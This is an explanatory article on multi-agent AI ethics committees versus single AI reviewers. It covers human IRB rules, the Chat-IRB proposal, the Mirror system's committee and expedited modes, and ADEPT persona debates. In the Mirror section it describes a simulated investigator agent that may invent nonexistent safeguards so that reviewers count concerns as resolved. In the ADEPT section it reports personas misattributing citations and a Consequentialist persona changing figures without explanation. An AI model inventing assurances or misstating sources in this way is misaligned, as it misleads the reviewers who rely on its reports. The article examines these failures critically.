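# AI Ethics Committees and Single AI Reviewers: How Multi-Agent Deliberation Works and How Experts Compare the Results

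## Ethics committees and their AI counterparts

An AI ethics committee is a software system in which several copies of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, review the same case from different points of view and issue a joint opinion. (The name can also mean a group of people who oversee a company's use of AI, which is a different subject.) The software imitates human ethics committees. For decades, hospitals and universities have sent research proposals and difficult medical cases to committees of people from different professions, assuming that such a group will notice problems that one expert would miss. Developers of AI committees make the same assumption, which needs testing because one language model can review a case alone with less computation.

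### What human committees do

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews studies on human participants before they start. The Health Research Authority's *UK Research Ethics Committee Policy Document published* (2026) states that the purpose of these committees in Britain is to protect the rights, safety, dignity and wellbeing of research participants.

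The committee works from a dossier containing the research protocol and its attachments. In China, the National Health Commission's *Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research* (2023) require researchers to submit documents including the research plan with any animal data, the consent form, proof of where biological samples and data came from, the recruitment advertisements and a declaration of conflicts of interest. The committee has 30 days to respond, or generally 72 hours in an emergency such as an epidemic.

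An ethics board returns a list of concerns, usually some requests for changes, and a verdict. The main US regulation on the subject is the Common Rule. *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, sets out its revised wording. A board may approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it. If it disapproves the study, it must give reasons and let the investigator respond. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that the study minimises risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, that the selection of participants is equitable and that the researchers will seek informed consent.

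The Common Rule also excludes the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, from the risks that a board should consider. The Chinese Measures, by contrast, list whether a study involves socially sensitive ethical issues as a point for review. A concern that one committee should raise may therefore fall outside another's remit, which makes it harder to score an AI system by the number of issues it finds.

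Some studies can be reviewed without a full committee meeting. In the United States, the chair or one or more experienced members can carry out an expedited review if the study falls into a published low-risk category or the researchers only want a minor change to an approved study. Even a single expedited reviewer has all the committee's powers, including approval, except the power to disapprove a study. Disapproval requires a full committee meeting with a majority of members present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. China's summary procedure requires at least two members, and if they disagree, the study goes to a full meeting.

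A clinical ethics committee instead advises on the care of a particular patient, for example when a family wants to continue life support and the doctors believe that further treatment only prolongs suffering. The committee hears the medical facts and the views of the people involved. Its conclusions are usually advisory, and the clinicians and the patient or family still decide. The committee seldom has a protocol to check against legal criteria, so its members spend more time weighing options and less looking for omissions in a document.

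### Why the rules require mixed membership

*IRB membership* (2020), section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a US institutional review board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must have primary concerns in scientific areas and at least one in nonscientific areas. At least one must have no affiliation with the institution, personally or through immediate family. A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable groups, such as children or prisoners, must consider including someone who has worked with them. Chinese committees must have at least seven members, whom institutions choose from experts in life science, medicine, bioethics, law and other fields and from members of the public outside the institution. The committee must include members of different genders, and in regions with ethnic minority populations the institution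 should consider including minority members.

The US text gives two reasons for mixed membership. Varying backgrounds promote "complete and adequate review", since a board needs people who know the law, institutional policy and professional standards against which it judges a study. Expertise and diversity, including sensitivity to community attitudes, also promote respect for the board's advice. An AI system can at most reproduce the completeness of the review. A language model instructed to speak as a lay member may well raise a point that a layperson would raise, but it does not come from the community and cannot be accountable to anyone there.

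The governance group for AI tools in New Zealand's public health service uses a checklist with eight perspectives (technical, data, legal, ethical, equity, Māori, consumer and clinician), and its membership reflects them, according to WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026). The group considered an algorithm to identify patients with less than six months to live, which is a criterion in the country's assisted dying law. The algorithm appeared feasible and potentially accurate, but the group raised concerns about who would see the prediction, when they would see it, and whether clinicians would come to rely on it without noticing. WHO does not report which member raised which concern, so the case does not show whether the mixed membership made a difference.

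### The AI vocabulary

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a short word or a fragment of a word. By predicting one token after another, it can write summaries, answers and arguments. A prompt is the text, including any instructions, that a person or another program gives the model. An agent is usually an AI system that is given a goal and carries out the steps towards it without further human input, but in the systems discussed here the word often means something simpler. A reviewer agent is one instance of a language model instructed to review a case, and its role prompt specifies whom it speaks for, such as a legal expert or a lay member.

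In a committee-style system, several reviewer agents assess the same case, and the system merges their findings into one opinion. Many also include a discussion in which the agents read and reply to one another's statements. The baseline for a committee is a single reviewer, one model that reviews the whole case alone.

To fine-tune a model, developers continue its training on a smaller, more specialised collection of texts, such as past committee decisions, which adjusts some of its numerical weights. A role prompt does not change the weights. Two agents with different role prompts may therefore be the same model with the same knowledge and gaps, whereas the lawyer and the physician on a human committee have had different educations and careers.

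### Finding issues and reaching a verdict

Suppose a professor wants to recruit her own students for a sleep study and keep their location data for ten years. A reviewer might note that the students may feel pressure to take part and that the location data could identify them. Listing the ethical problems a case raises is called issue identification. The verdict is the decision to approve the study, require that someone else do the recruiting, or reject it. Two reviewers can list the same problems but reach opposite verdicts because they weigh them differently. They can also agree on a verdict for different reasons.

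A committee may help with listing problems but not with reaching a verdict. A problem that only one member notices can still go on the list, but when the committee chooses a verdict, that member has to persuade the others or be outvoted. Human committees keep some record of both tasks. US boards must record the votes, the basis for requiring changes and a summary of the discussion of disputed issues, and Chinese committees must record dissenting opinions in detail.

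### The Chat-IRB proposal and its critics

Human review is slow, expensive and often inconsistent. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) describes overworked offices, boards that interpret the same regulations differently, and the lack of any searchable record of past decisions. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues, 2026) cites IRB budgets of about $295,000 to $2.5 million, depending on staff and the number of active studies.

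Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose that each board should have its own language model. Developers would fine-tune an existing model twice, first on general material about research ethics and regulation, and then on the institution's policies and past decisions. The model would also look up documents in the board's files as it writes, so that readers can see what its answers are based on. It would screen incoming dossiers for missing information and potential ethical concerns, and suggest whether each needs expedited or full review. It would write a preliminary report, with a tentative assessment of risks and benefits, as a starting point for the human reviewers. It would also compare a board's proposed decision with earlier ones, and members could ask it for precedents during a meeting. People would still make the difficult judgements and final decisions.

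The paper contains no experiment and calls for pilot studies. It draws on an early test in which four language models reviewed seven case studies. Each model identified several ethical issues in each case, but there were also key omissions. Chat-IRB is a single model that advises a human committee, so it is closer to a single AI reviewer than to committee-style systems such as Mirror.

The proposal's method of checking the model rewards agreement with the board. Evaluators would compare the model's output with past human decisions on similar cases, alongside assessments by IRB staff and members. After deployment, differences between its output and the board's final decision would be used to train it further. The model would learn local standards, as intended, but if it found a real issue that the board had missed, the comparison would count that as a discrepancy to correct. Porsdam Mann and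 colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the training data may carry over blind spots from earlier reviews, for example about populations those reviews overlooked.

The most practical objection is over-reliance. Members who believe the software has already done the hard part may read less closely and, over time, lose the skill. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept this and suggest training, reminders in the model's output, and clear rules on when human judgement takes precedence. Hosseini and colleagues doubt that having a person involved is enough. They point to retracted papers whose AI-generated errors got past authors, editors and peer reviewers, and they note that thorough checking could use up the time the software saves. They would accept AI after the human members have finished their review, to raise ethical issues the members overlooked. The two papers seem to disagree mainly about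 this order. A preliminary report can shape what members look for. A list that arrives after their review avoids this problem but doesn't reduce how much they have to read.

Hosseini and colleagues worry about bias from cultural assumptions in the training data. They also worry that if researchers write an application with one company's model and the committee reviews it with another model from the same company, the result could be an echo chamber that is too favourable to the application. An AI committee made of copies of one model seems open to the same objection, since all its members share the same training data.

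Ethical review also involves value judgements that someone must answer for, and a program cannot be held to account. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that AI should never make the final decision, and that regulations should explicitly bar it from voting or counting towards a quorum. They stress that errors in ethics review can stay hidden until someone is injured, because dossiers and opinions are not public. One of their examples is the death of Ellen Roche in a trial at Johns Hopkins University, which federal investigators attributed in part to an inadequate review of the literature on the drug's risks. However, people made that mistake without any AI, and it was a failure to find an issue, which is a task where a second reader, human or AI, might be useful.

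Some of the critics' evidence also comes from older models. One study they cite put ten scenarios to ChatGPT, Poe Assistant and Google Bard and found incomplete or inconsistent risk assessments, but it did not evaluate the quality of the answers. Such results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The arguments about responsibility and lost skills do not depend on how good the model is, and they apply more strongly to its verdict than to its list of issues.

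### What regulators and institutions have done

Official bodies have written less about using AI as an ethics reviewer than about research that uses AI. The *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from Australia's NHMRC helps committees assess such research. The Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026) covers researchers' use of AI and the training of committee members, but includes no measures for AI as a reviewer. WHO, however, devotes a chapter to the risks and benefits of using AI for ethics review.

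The University of Queensland's *Guide for AI use in UQ Ethics Applications* (2026) permits applicants to use generative AI to assist human judgement but not replace it. Newcastle University's *Ethics Guidance Note AI and Research Ethics* bars reviewers from using AI tools because of concerns about confidentiality and data protection. Running a model on the university's own computers might address those concerns. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), which covers funding decisions rather than ethics review, is stricter. It bars reviewers from using even a local model to summarise a proposal in place of reading it, or to assess its merit, because understanding and judging the proposal are the reviewer's own task.

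Britain's Animals in Science Committee, which advises the government on animal research, has left open whether AI should assist ethical review. In *Generative AI in animals in science*, its chair, Robinson (2026), gave a minister a list of possible uses, including summarising the key ethical issues in an application, making a first analysis of harms and benefits, and helping review bodies deliberate. She endorsed none of them, warned about fabricated references, data security and public trust, and asked for clear guidance.

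There have been few actual trials. Hosseini and colleagues report one from the University of Pittsburgh, where researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to screen animal research protocols for common errors before human experts looked for more complex ethical and scientific issues. Average precision was 80% or higher, meaning that on average at least four in five flagged errors were real, but precision does not measure how many errors the models missed. The models had trouble with information in tables, such as classifications of pain and distress.

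In all these proposals and trials, AI assists a human committee. Software that takes the committee's role raises two further questions. The first is whether several reviewer agents find more of the ethical issues in a dossier than one model working alone. The second is how anyone could tell, since there is no answer key and human committees often disagree about the same study.

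## How an AI ethics committee works: the Mirror system

A team at Fudan University has built Mirror, an AI system that reviews the ethics of research proposals in two modes. The expedited mode checks low-risk studies against a large set of rules. The committee mode handles studies whose problems go beyond the rules by simulating a meeting at which experts question the researcher. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Mirror* and compare each mode with general-purpose language models.

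Both modes run on EthicsLLM, a small language model for research ethics. The team made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, on about 41,000 questions compiled from ethics texts and regulations. Each question came with an answer and the reasoning that leads to it. Little of the data came from the archives of real ethics committees, because privacy rules restrict access to them. EthicsLLM has therefore probably learned more about what ethics rules require than about how committee members argue.

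### The members of the committee

The simulated committee follows the membership rules in the Chinese Measures for ethical review, with one expert agent for each kind of expertise listed there. An ethics reviewer checks the study against basic ethical principles. A life sciences expert looks at scientific validity and biosafety, a medical expert at clinical risk and the protection of participants, and a legal expert at laws and regulations. A disciplinary expert judges the methods by the standards of the study's field. A social representative stands in for the outside members of a human committee and considers fairness, effects on society and vulnerable groups.

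The system assigns each expert agent a gender at random to reflect the rule on gender. Ding and colleagues do not test whether this changes what the agents write.

Two other agents take part but do not judge the study. An ethics secretary organises the review and records the outcome but has no vote. A simulated principal investigator (the researcher who leads a study) answers the experts' questions about the proposal.

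### From separate reviews to a joint report

The six experts first review the dossier separately, each listing concerns along ten dimensions: risk minimisation, scientific validity, informed consent, data protection, justice, vulnerability, conflicts of interest, compensation, accountability, and coordination between jurisdictions. The system therefore examines the dossier from up to sixty combinations of role and topic before any agent responds to another. A single reviewer that reads the dossier once searches much less, so a committee of this kind might find more issues even without discussion.

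The system then takes up the concerns one at a time, in an exchange between the relevant expert and the investigator agent. In the case of the professor who wants to recruit her own students for a sleep study, the social representative might object that students find it hard to refuse their teacher. The investigator agent might answer that participation is voluntary. If the social representative replies that saying so in the consent form does not remove the pressure, the investigator agent might offer to have a colleague do the recruiting. A concern is provisionally resolved if the expert finds the answer adequate, and stays open if they reach the maximum number of rounds without settling it.

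In the stage that Ding and colleagues call a debate, each expert questions the investigator agent rather than the other experts. The paper describes no step at which, for example, the legal expert replies to the medical expert. This separation partly protects minority views, because no colleague can talk an expert out of a valid concern. It also means that nobody on the committee can correct an expert who has misread the dossier, or build on a point that another expert has only partly understood.

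The questioning can remove a concern from the list, but the design has no step for adding one. If the questioning works well, it improves precision by removing mistaken concerns when the investigator agent points to the passage that answers them. Coverage, the share of a case's real issues that a review finds, depends on the separate reviews done before the questioning.

Finally, the secretary merges the open issues into one report. The report identifies the field of expertise behind each concern and recommends changes to the protocol, extra safeguards or another review with new documents. It also records any disagreements between the experts that the secretary cannot reconcile. The secretary has to infer these disagreements from separate statements because the experts don't respond to one another.

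### What a simulated investigator can invent

The investigator agent has only the dossier to work from, and many of the experts' questions are about things the dossier leaves out. A language model may produce a plausible answer anyway. If the legal expert asks who could link the students' location data to their names, the agent might reply that an independent data manager will hold the key. The expert could reasonably accept this, and the concern would count as resolved although no such manager exists. When a real investigator gives the same assurance, the committee can make it a condition of approval and hold the investigator to it. Mirror's design encourages such answers, because the investigator agent can propose new safeguards as well as explain existing ones, and Ding and colleagues describe no check of its replies against the dossier.

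The harm from an invented assurance depends on what the secretary reports, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the main text, the secretary consolidates the unresolved issues, but in the caption to the workflow diagram, the final report also covers resolved ones. If the report shows a resolved concern next to the reply that settled it, a human reader can notice that the promised safeguard is not in the protocol. If the report omits resolved concerns, nobody would know if an invented reply removed a real issue that the separate reviews had found.

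Research on a similar task suggests that the danger is real. Some researchers have trained language models to draft authors' replies to criticisms from journal and conference reviewers. *Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained directly on past replies often fabricate experimental results or commit the authors to unverified claims. The system it presents first separates the criticisms that the manuscript can answer from those that require new work. It answers the first kind with links to passages in the manuscript. For the second, it writes a task for the authors and leaves a visible placeholder in the draft reply. An investigator agent could likewise mark a safeguard as something to ask the real investigator about.

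Ma and colleagues' system also checks that the replies to different reviewers do not contradict each other. Mirror may need such a check because it handles each concern in a separate conversation. For example, the investigator agent could promise the legal expert to delete the students' data within a year, and promise the medical expert to contact the same students again after five years.

Simulated patients, which researchers use to test medical AI, offer another model. *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds its patients from 1,193 anonymised psychiatric records. When the AI doctor requests an examination that is not in the record, the simulated hospital returns "result unavailable". An ethics review that followed the same rule would leave a concern open whenever the dossier did not answer it.

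There is some evidence that simulated respondents stay close to their source. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test of AI agents in general practice, two senior physicians read 32 complete conversations between AI doctors and simulated patients and found 96.9% of the patients' turns consistent with the medical record. However, a doctor mostly asks about symptoms and history, which a medical record usually covers, while an ethics reviewer looks for gaps. Invented answers could be much more common in ethics review, but Ding and colleagues did not measure how often they occur. The investigator agent does not invent an answer every time. In the two cases they published, it had no adequate answer to the expert's question, and the concern stayed open.

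### Ten synthetic dossiers and two published cases

To test the committee mode, senior ethics experts wrote ten synthetic research proposals with dilemmas that no rule settles, such as an unclear level of risk, conflicting obligations, concerns that cross disciplines, or participants from vulnerable groups. The baselines were two single reviewers, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each received the full dossier and the same instruction template as the committee.

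Ethics experts then read the three outputs for a case side by side. They wrote free-form assessments of whether each system had identified the important ethical issues, deliberated coherently and made recommendations a researcher could act on. Ding and colleagues did not use scores because they hold that open-ended deliberation "does not admit objective quantitative metrics". They published two of the ten cases.

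One is a study of a hereditary disease in families, in which the researchers would draw up family trees showing who has the disease and offer optional genetic testing. Both baselines raised informed consent, privacy and the security of the genetic data. Neither mentioned that a test could reveal that a child is not biologically related to one of the stated parents, known as misattributed parentage. Mirror's genetic-medicine expert raised it, although the dossier did not mention it. The investigator agent could not give a clear protocol for telling the family or offering psychological support, and Mirror listed the issue as unresolved, to be clarified in a revised proposal.

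This is a serious omission, and a committee would be right to ask about it. But the paper calls it a "well-documented risk" of family genetics, so one knowledgeable reviewer could have raised it without any discussion. The agent that raised it is not among the six roles the paper lists, presumably because the disciplinary expert takes on whatever specialism a dossier needs. If so, a single reviewer prompted to act as a specialist in genetic medicine might have made the same point.

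It is also unclear which stage produced the concern. Experts are supposed to list their concerns before the questioning starts, but in the case description the expert raises misattributed parentage during deliberation. If the concern was already on the expert's list, the separate review found it, and the questioning only confirmed that the proposal had no plan for it. If it first came up in the exchange with the investigator agent, the questioning can add new issues, which would be a stronger argument for including that stage.

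The other published case is a clinical trial of a herbal formula for a chronic condition. The formula belongs to a Chinese legal category, "food–medicine homology", for substances that serve both as food and as traditional medicine. GPT-4.1 and the DeepSeek model found no major ethical concerns, citing complete documentation, standard recruitment criteria and appropriate safety monitoring. Mirror's traditional-medicine expert, also missing from the list of roles, asked whether anyone had tested each ingredient for toxicity or classified its risk for the patients in this trial. The dossier had no evidence on harmful interactions or on which patients should avoid the formula. The investigator agent could not supply any, so Mirror left the issue open and asked for more pharmacological information.

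It is harder to say that the baselines missed something here, because the formula is widely used and has a recognised legal status, and Mirror asked for evidence without finding that the trial broke a rule. Ding and colleagues argue that real committees make such requests of early-stage trials of traditional medicines. That seems plausible, since an ingredient that is safe in a meal may not be safe when taken daily alongside prescription drugs. But such requests take up researchers' time, and a system that always asks for more documents will sometimes look thorough without having found a problem. The paper does not report how important the experts considered this concern, or how many of Mirror's other concerns they thought unfounded.

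### Whether the comparison isolates deliberation

The committee runs on EthicsLLM and the baselines do not, so they differ in the underlying model as well as in deliberation. The setup therefore doesn't support Ding and colleagues' claim that it "isolates the effect of multi-agent deliberation" from that of a single model's reasoning.

The team's own test of ethical knowledge indicates how much this matters. Its 8,498 questions cover general research ethics and the regulations for ethics review. When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, EthicsLLM got 76% of the general questions and 66% of the regulatory ones right. GPT-4.1 scored 73% and 62%, and Qwen3-8B, the model EthicsLLM is based on, scored 65% and 54%. EthicsLLM had an advantage because the general questions come from the same collection as its training data, although the team had held these ones back. Fine-tuning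 could therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of a committee in the comparison with GPT-4.1.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, outscored EthicsLLM, with 83% and 82%. R1 reasons at length before it answers. EthicsLLM did worse when it reasoned first, scoring 69% and 63%, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the reasoning in its training data and the original model's style. If a committee running on EthicsLLM found issues that R1 missed, that would be a point in favour of the committee, because EthicsLLM has considerably less knowledge than R1.

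It is unclear whether R1 took part. The description of the experiment lists DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline, but the account of the two cases refers to DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in long reasoning and has no score on the knowledge test. The model that overlooked misattributed parentage may therefore have been the most knowledgeable one in the paper or a weaker model from the same family.

A second inconsistency affects the conclusion even more. In the description of the experiment, each baseline acts as "an individual expert reviewer", but in the account of the cases, Mirror, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 run "under identical committee configurations". If the second phrase is accurate, the other two models also played six experts, a secretary and an investigator, and the differences between the three outputs reflect the underlying model. The two cases would then be evidence for fine-tuning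 but would not show whether a committee does better than one reviewer. The phrase may instead be loose wording for identical dossiers and instructions. In that case the baselines were single reviewers, but the comparison changes the model, the roles, the amount of computation and the questioning at once. Only a series of baselines that adds these one at a time could separate their effects.

Even a large difference between the systems would be hard to judge from two cases out of ten. Ding and colleagues present the two cases as representative but do not explain how they chose them. They report that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to give high-level assessments and rarely questioned what a dossier left out, but they give no count. They also do not report whether either baseline raised a valid issue that Mirror missed, which matters just as much for deciding which system to use. The experts who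 wrote the dossiers knew which dilemmas they had put in, so the team could at least have reported how many of those each system found.

The paper also doesn't report how many experts took part, how much they agreed, or whether the team hid which system had written each report. Experts who know that one of the three reports comes from their colleagues' new system may read it more generously. The experts' assessments are unpublished, so readers have only the team's summary of the two cases.

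The two cases do show that a committee of this kind can raise specific, useful concerns beyond the usual remarks about consent and privacy, using a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They don't show whether the deliberation contributed to those concerns. The models on both sides are also old by the standards of late 2026. Ding and colleagues note that EthicsLLM's size limits its ability to reason about long documents and to deliberate, so a committee of stronger models might do better, though a stronger single reviewer might too.

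### The expedited mode as a contrast

The evidence is much better for Mirror's expedited mode, which doesn't use a committee. A language model first breaks a collection of regulations into single rules. Each rule has four parts: a condition, a subject, a word such as "must" or "may not", and an action. For example, if a study involves children, the investigator must obtain a guardian's consent. The system merges equivalent rules and sorts them by type of research, such as biomedical or social. Human experts then correct the conditions, where the software makes most of its mistakes.

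The system first identifies the type of research in a dossier and the parties involved, such as participants, institutions or people who control data. It then selects every rule that applies to them, not just the most relevant ones, because Ding and colleagues consider a missed obligation worse than an unnecessary check. For each rule, a search finds twenty passages in the dossier that may be relevant to it and keeps the best five. The language model uses the rule and these passages to decide whether the study complies, and gives a reason with references to the text. The final report summarizes the main risks and lists the result for every rule in an appendix.

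The team tested this on 100 real dossiers after removing identifying details. Experts had marked the rules that each dossier violated, and their annotations served as a reference list. The general-purpose models reviewed each dossier twice, once given only the dossier and once as part of the rule pipeline. In the table, recall means the same as coverage.

| Model | Recall, dossier only | Recall, rule pipeline | Precision, dossier only | Precision, rule pipeline |
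|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| EthicsLLM | no figure | 0.94 | no figure | 0.76 |

The pipeline raised GPT-4.1's recall from 0.15 to 0.63 and also improved its precision. Some of this gain may come from how the test works. The experts recorded violations of particular rules, but a model given only the dossier isn't told which rules those are. It could identify a real problem and get no credit because its description matches no rule on the list. The low scores in the dossier-only columns therefore probably understate what the models detected.

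The effect of fine-tuning is easier to interpret because Qwen3-8B and EthicsLLM, its fine-tuned version, had the same rules, passages and prompts. Recall was 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.94 for EthicsLLM, but about one in four of the violations that EthicsLLM flagged was wrong. Ding and colleagues caution that most of the dossiers were fairly standard life-science studies, with few high-risk trials or sensitive social research, so the recall of 0.94 may not hold for harder material.

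These numbers concern violations of written rules, while the committee mode is meant to find problems the rules do not cover, so they do not rule out that discussion helps with subtler problems. But they show that a review can improve a lot for other reasons, which makes it risky to credit discussion with an improvement when the model and the instructions also changed. The committee may succeed for the same reason as the pipeline. Both replace one broad question about a dossier with many narrow ones, and that alone may bring out issues that a model skips in a general review.

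Experts also rated the reports' professionalism, meaning how clear and complete they were and how much they read like the work of an ethics committee. GPT-4.1 found four times as many violations with the pipeline as on its own, but its professionalism score barely changed, from 0.41 to 0.40. With the same pipeline, EthicsLLM scored 0.79 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.25, so fine-tuning had evidently taught EthicsLLM to write like an ethics office. The experts who compared the committee's output with that of the baselines may also have responded to professionalism, in which case a preference for Mirror's reports would reflect their style as well as their content.

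### Mirror in use

The version of Mirror in use seems to resemble the expedited mode. Fudan University's *AI-Empowered Technology Ethics Review* (2025) announced the first release, which had a fine-tuned model of eight billion parameters and four modules to update, organise, match and check rules. The university and its Zhongshan Hospital were already piloting it. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) listed five functions for the second release: preliminary review, risk identification, report writing, answering questions during a review, and checking that a dossier is complete. Neither announcement mentions a simulated committee or gives error rates. The university says the software is meant to help researchers and ethics experts, not to replace committees.

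Sina's *AI赋能科技伦理审查再升级* (2026), a Chinese article that first appeared on a channel of the China Association for Science and Technology, reports that the developers attribute the system's reviewing ability to rules for each field, expert annotations and expert feedback. This explanation also leaves out deliberation. The developers use the feedback to train the model further, so that its priorities and standards move closer to specialists'. They have done this for basic research and medical AI. For the other fields they plan to cover, including medical devices and organ transplantation, they have so far prepared only the rules and background material.

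## Giving each reviewer a role

Mirror's experts share one model and differ only in their role prompts. A role prompt can be a single sentence or a page of instructions. It can direct the model's attention to matters that a general reviewer skips, but it cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. If a model has never encountered a new data protection rule, telling it to act as a lawyer won't supply that rule, and the model may invent one instead.

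### What the prompt contains

ADEPT is a program in which role-playing agents debate a medical dilemma and vote on it. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) published the agents' role descriptions, which he calls personas. Each persona is a text file with fields for its principle, theoretical approach, core questions, decision criteria, style of argument and forbidden moves. Some also list key texts. Zohny drew the content from philosophy, law, professional codes and the published views of stakeholders.

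| Field | Disability-Rights Advocate | Consequentialist |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Disabled people have equal worth and full moral agency | Only its outcomes make an action right or wrong |
| A core question | Does any criterion indirectly penalise disability? | Which alternative has the highest expected value? |
| A decision criterion | Reject any option that discriminates | Choose the greatest net benefit for everyone affected |
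| A forbidden move | Devaluing disabled lives through judgements about their quality | Appealing to rights without pointing to consequences |

The core questions help an agent find issues. A general reviewer may treat a survival score as a neutral measurement, but an agent that has to ask whether the score penalises disability has a reason to examine it. The decision criteria and forbidden moves affect the verdict more, and can settle it in advance. For example, ADEPT's Deontologist is forbidden to trade one person's rights for another's gain, so it could hardly vote to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another.

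Roles also differ in who can check them. A professional role, such as a legal or medical expert, is meant to provide specialist knowledge, and a real lawyer or physician can tell whether its statements are correct. A role based on an ethical theory provides a way of weighing considerations, and a philosopher can tell whether the agent applies the theory faithfully. A stakeholder role speaks for people the decision affects, and they can best judge whether it represents them. ADEPT's intensive care nurse is both a professional and a stakeholder. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which agents argue with each other, distinguishes these personas from an agent's function in the procedure. Mirror's secretary has a function but no viewpoint of its own.

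### Six personas and 32 ventilators

In Zohny's test case, a regional health system in England expects 58 adult patients who will need a ventilator within 72 hours, and it has 32 machines. The panel must recommend one of four rules:

1. Give the ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess everyone every 48 hours, and reallocate a machine if its user's score worsens past a set threshold.
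2. Rank patients by the same score. If patients tie for the last ventilator, hold a lottery with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health service staff.
3. Allocate once by score, and continue treatment unless it becomes futile.
4. Follow the first rule, but add a point for front-line health workers and other essential workers.

OpenAI's o3 model played all six personas on each panel. The personas made opening statements, wrote rebuttals and then voted by secret ballot, giving their reasons. The advocate, the nurse, the Consequentialist and a Virtue Ethicist sat on both panels. The first panel also had a Catholic Bioethicist and a Care Ethicist, and Zohny replaced them with the Deontologist and a Legal Arbiter for the second.

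| Option | Votes on the first panel | Votes on the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reassess and reallocate | 2: Nurse, Consequentialist | 0 |
| 2. Lottery for ties | 4: Disability-Rights Advocate, Catholic Bioethicist, Virtue Ethicist, Care Ethicist | 4: Disability-Rights Advocate, Legal Arbiter, Consequentialist, Nurse |
| 3. Allocate once | 0 | 2: Deontologist, Virtue Ethicist |
| 4. Extra point for essential workers | 0 | 0 |

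Option 2 won by four votes to two in both debates, but three of the four retained personas changed their votes. The fourth, the Disability-Rights Advocate, chose option 2 both times and gave much the same reasons. The paper's abstract reports four changed positions, which does not match its vote tables.

The nurse first argued that reallocation would save the most lives, but in the second debate it objected to taking a ventilator from a patient who was benefiting from it purely to help someone else. The Consequentialist first estimated that option 1 would save six to nine more people than rules without reallocation. In the second debate it also counted lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma, and preferred option 2. Zohny notes that the Consequentialist never explained where the new figures came from, and calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient".

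The Virtue Ethicist moved to option 3 because, in its view, only that rule guaranteed that a hospital would keep its commitment to a patient already on a ventilator. The change may be smaller than it appears. Option 2 does not mention withdrawal, and most of its supporters assumed that it ruled out reallocation. On that reading, options 2 and 3 differ only in how they break a tie for the last machine. The Virtue Ethicist may have kept its values and changed only how it read option 2.

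Because the options were fixed, the ballot recorded the personas' verdicts but not the issues they identified. In the debates, the advocate warned that existing impairments inflate the severity scores of many disabled patients, so the scores may underestimate their chances. The nurse proposed giving each patient a trial of five to seven days on a ventilator instead of reassessing them after 48 hours. Zohny had no single reviewer for comparison, so it is unknown whether o3 would have made these points without a persona.

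The personas also got facts wrong. The Care Ethicist cited two papers on moral distress and public confidence, and Zohny found both attributions inaccurate. He warns that readers without legal training would have to verify the Legal Arbiter's statements about human rights law, and suggests connecting the personas to databases and web search. Giving a persona a professional role makes such errors more dangerous because readers tend to trust a confident expert.

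### Membership or chance

In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post summarising the work, Zohny writes that the nurse changed its vote after the legal adviser explained the consequences of withdrawing a ventilator. The paper says only that arguments from the Legal Arbiter or the Deontologist seem to have swayed the nurse. Even that is uncertain, because Zohny ran each panel only once.

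A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. ADEPT used 0.7, at which the same prompt can produce a different argument each time, and an early difference can change the rest of the debate. If each of the four retained personas were undecided between two options and picked one at random in each debate, at least three of them would change their votes 31% of the time, even if the panel stayed the same. The personas are probably more consistent than that, but two debates are too few to measure how much more.

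Setting the temperature to zero would not entirely remove variation between runs. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, ran teams of agents twice on the same mathematics problems at temperature zero, with identical prompts up to the first graded answer. On 102 of 1,598 problems, that answer was right in one run and wrong in the other.

Running fifty debates per panel would show how often each persona chose each option. If the nurse chose option 1 in 45 debates with the first panel and in 10 with the second, the new members would clearly matter. If it chose option 1 in about half the debates with either panel, the change that Zohny observed would be random variation. Replacing one member at a time would show whether the Legal Arbiter or the Deontologist had the effect. Zohny suspects that option 2 may have won twice because the model leans towards solutions that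 look fair and uncontroversial, so it would also help to ask o3 to vote without any persona.

### Choosing the panel to fit the case

ADEPT's user picks the panel, so a perspective that the user doesn't think to include will probably not be heard. CAMP, a medical diagnosis system described in *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026), leaves the choice to an agent that plays the attending physician. This agent reads the patient's record, identifies what is uncertain and writes role prompts for three specialists. Each prompt specifies a specialty and the evidence to examine, for example a neurologist who should consider an artery missing from a scan and the patient's gait. The specialists then vote to keep or refuse each candidate diagnosis, or stay neutral if it falls outside their field.

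The choices were plausible. Patients admitted to psychiatry received a psychiatrist in 70% of assignments, although the agent could not see which service had admitted them. Podiatry patients often got an endocrinologist, which makes sense because diabetes causes many foot problems.

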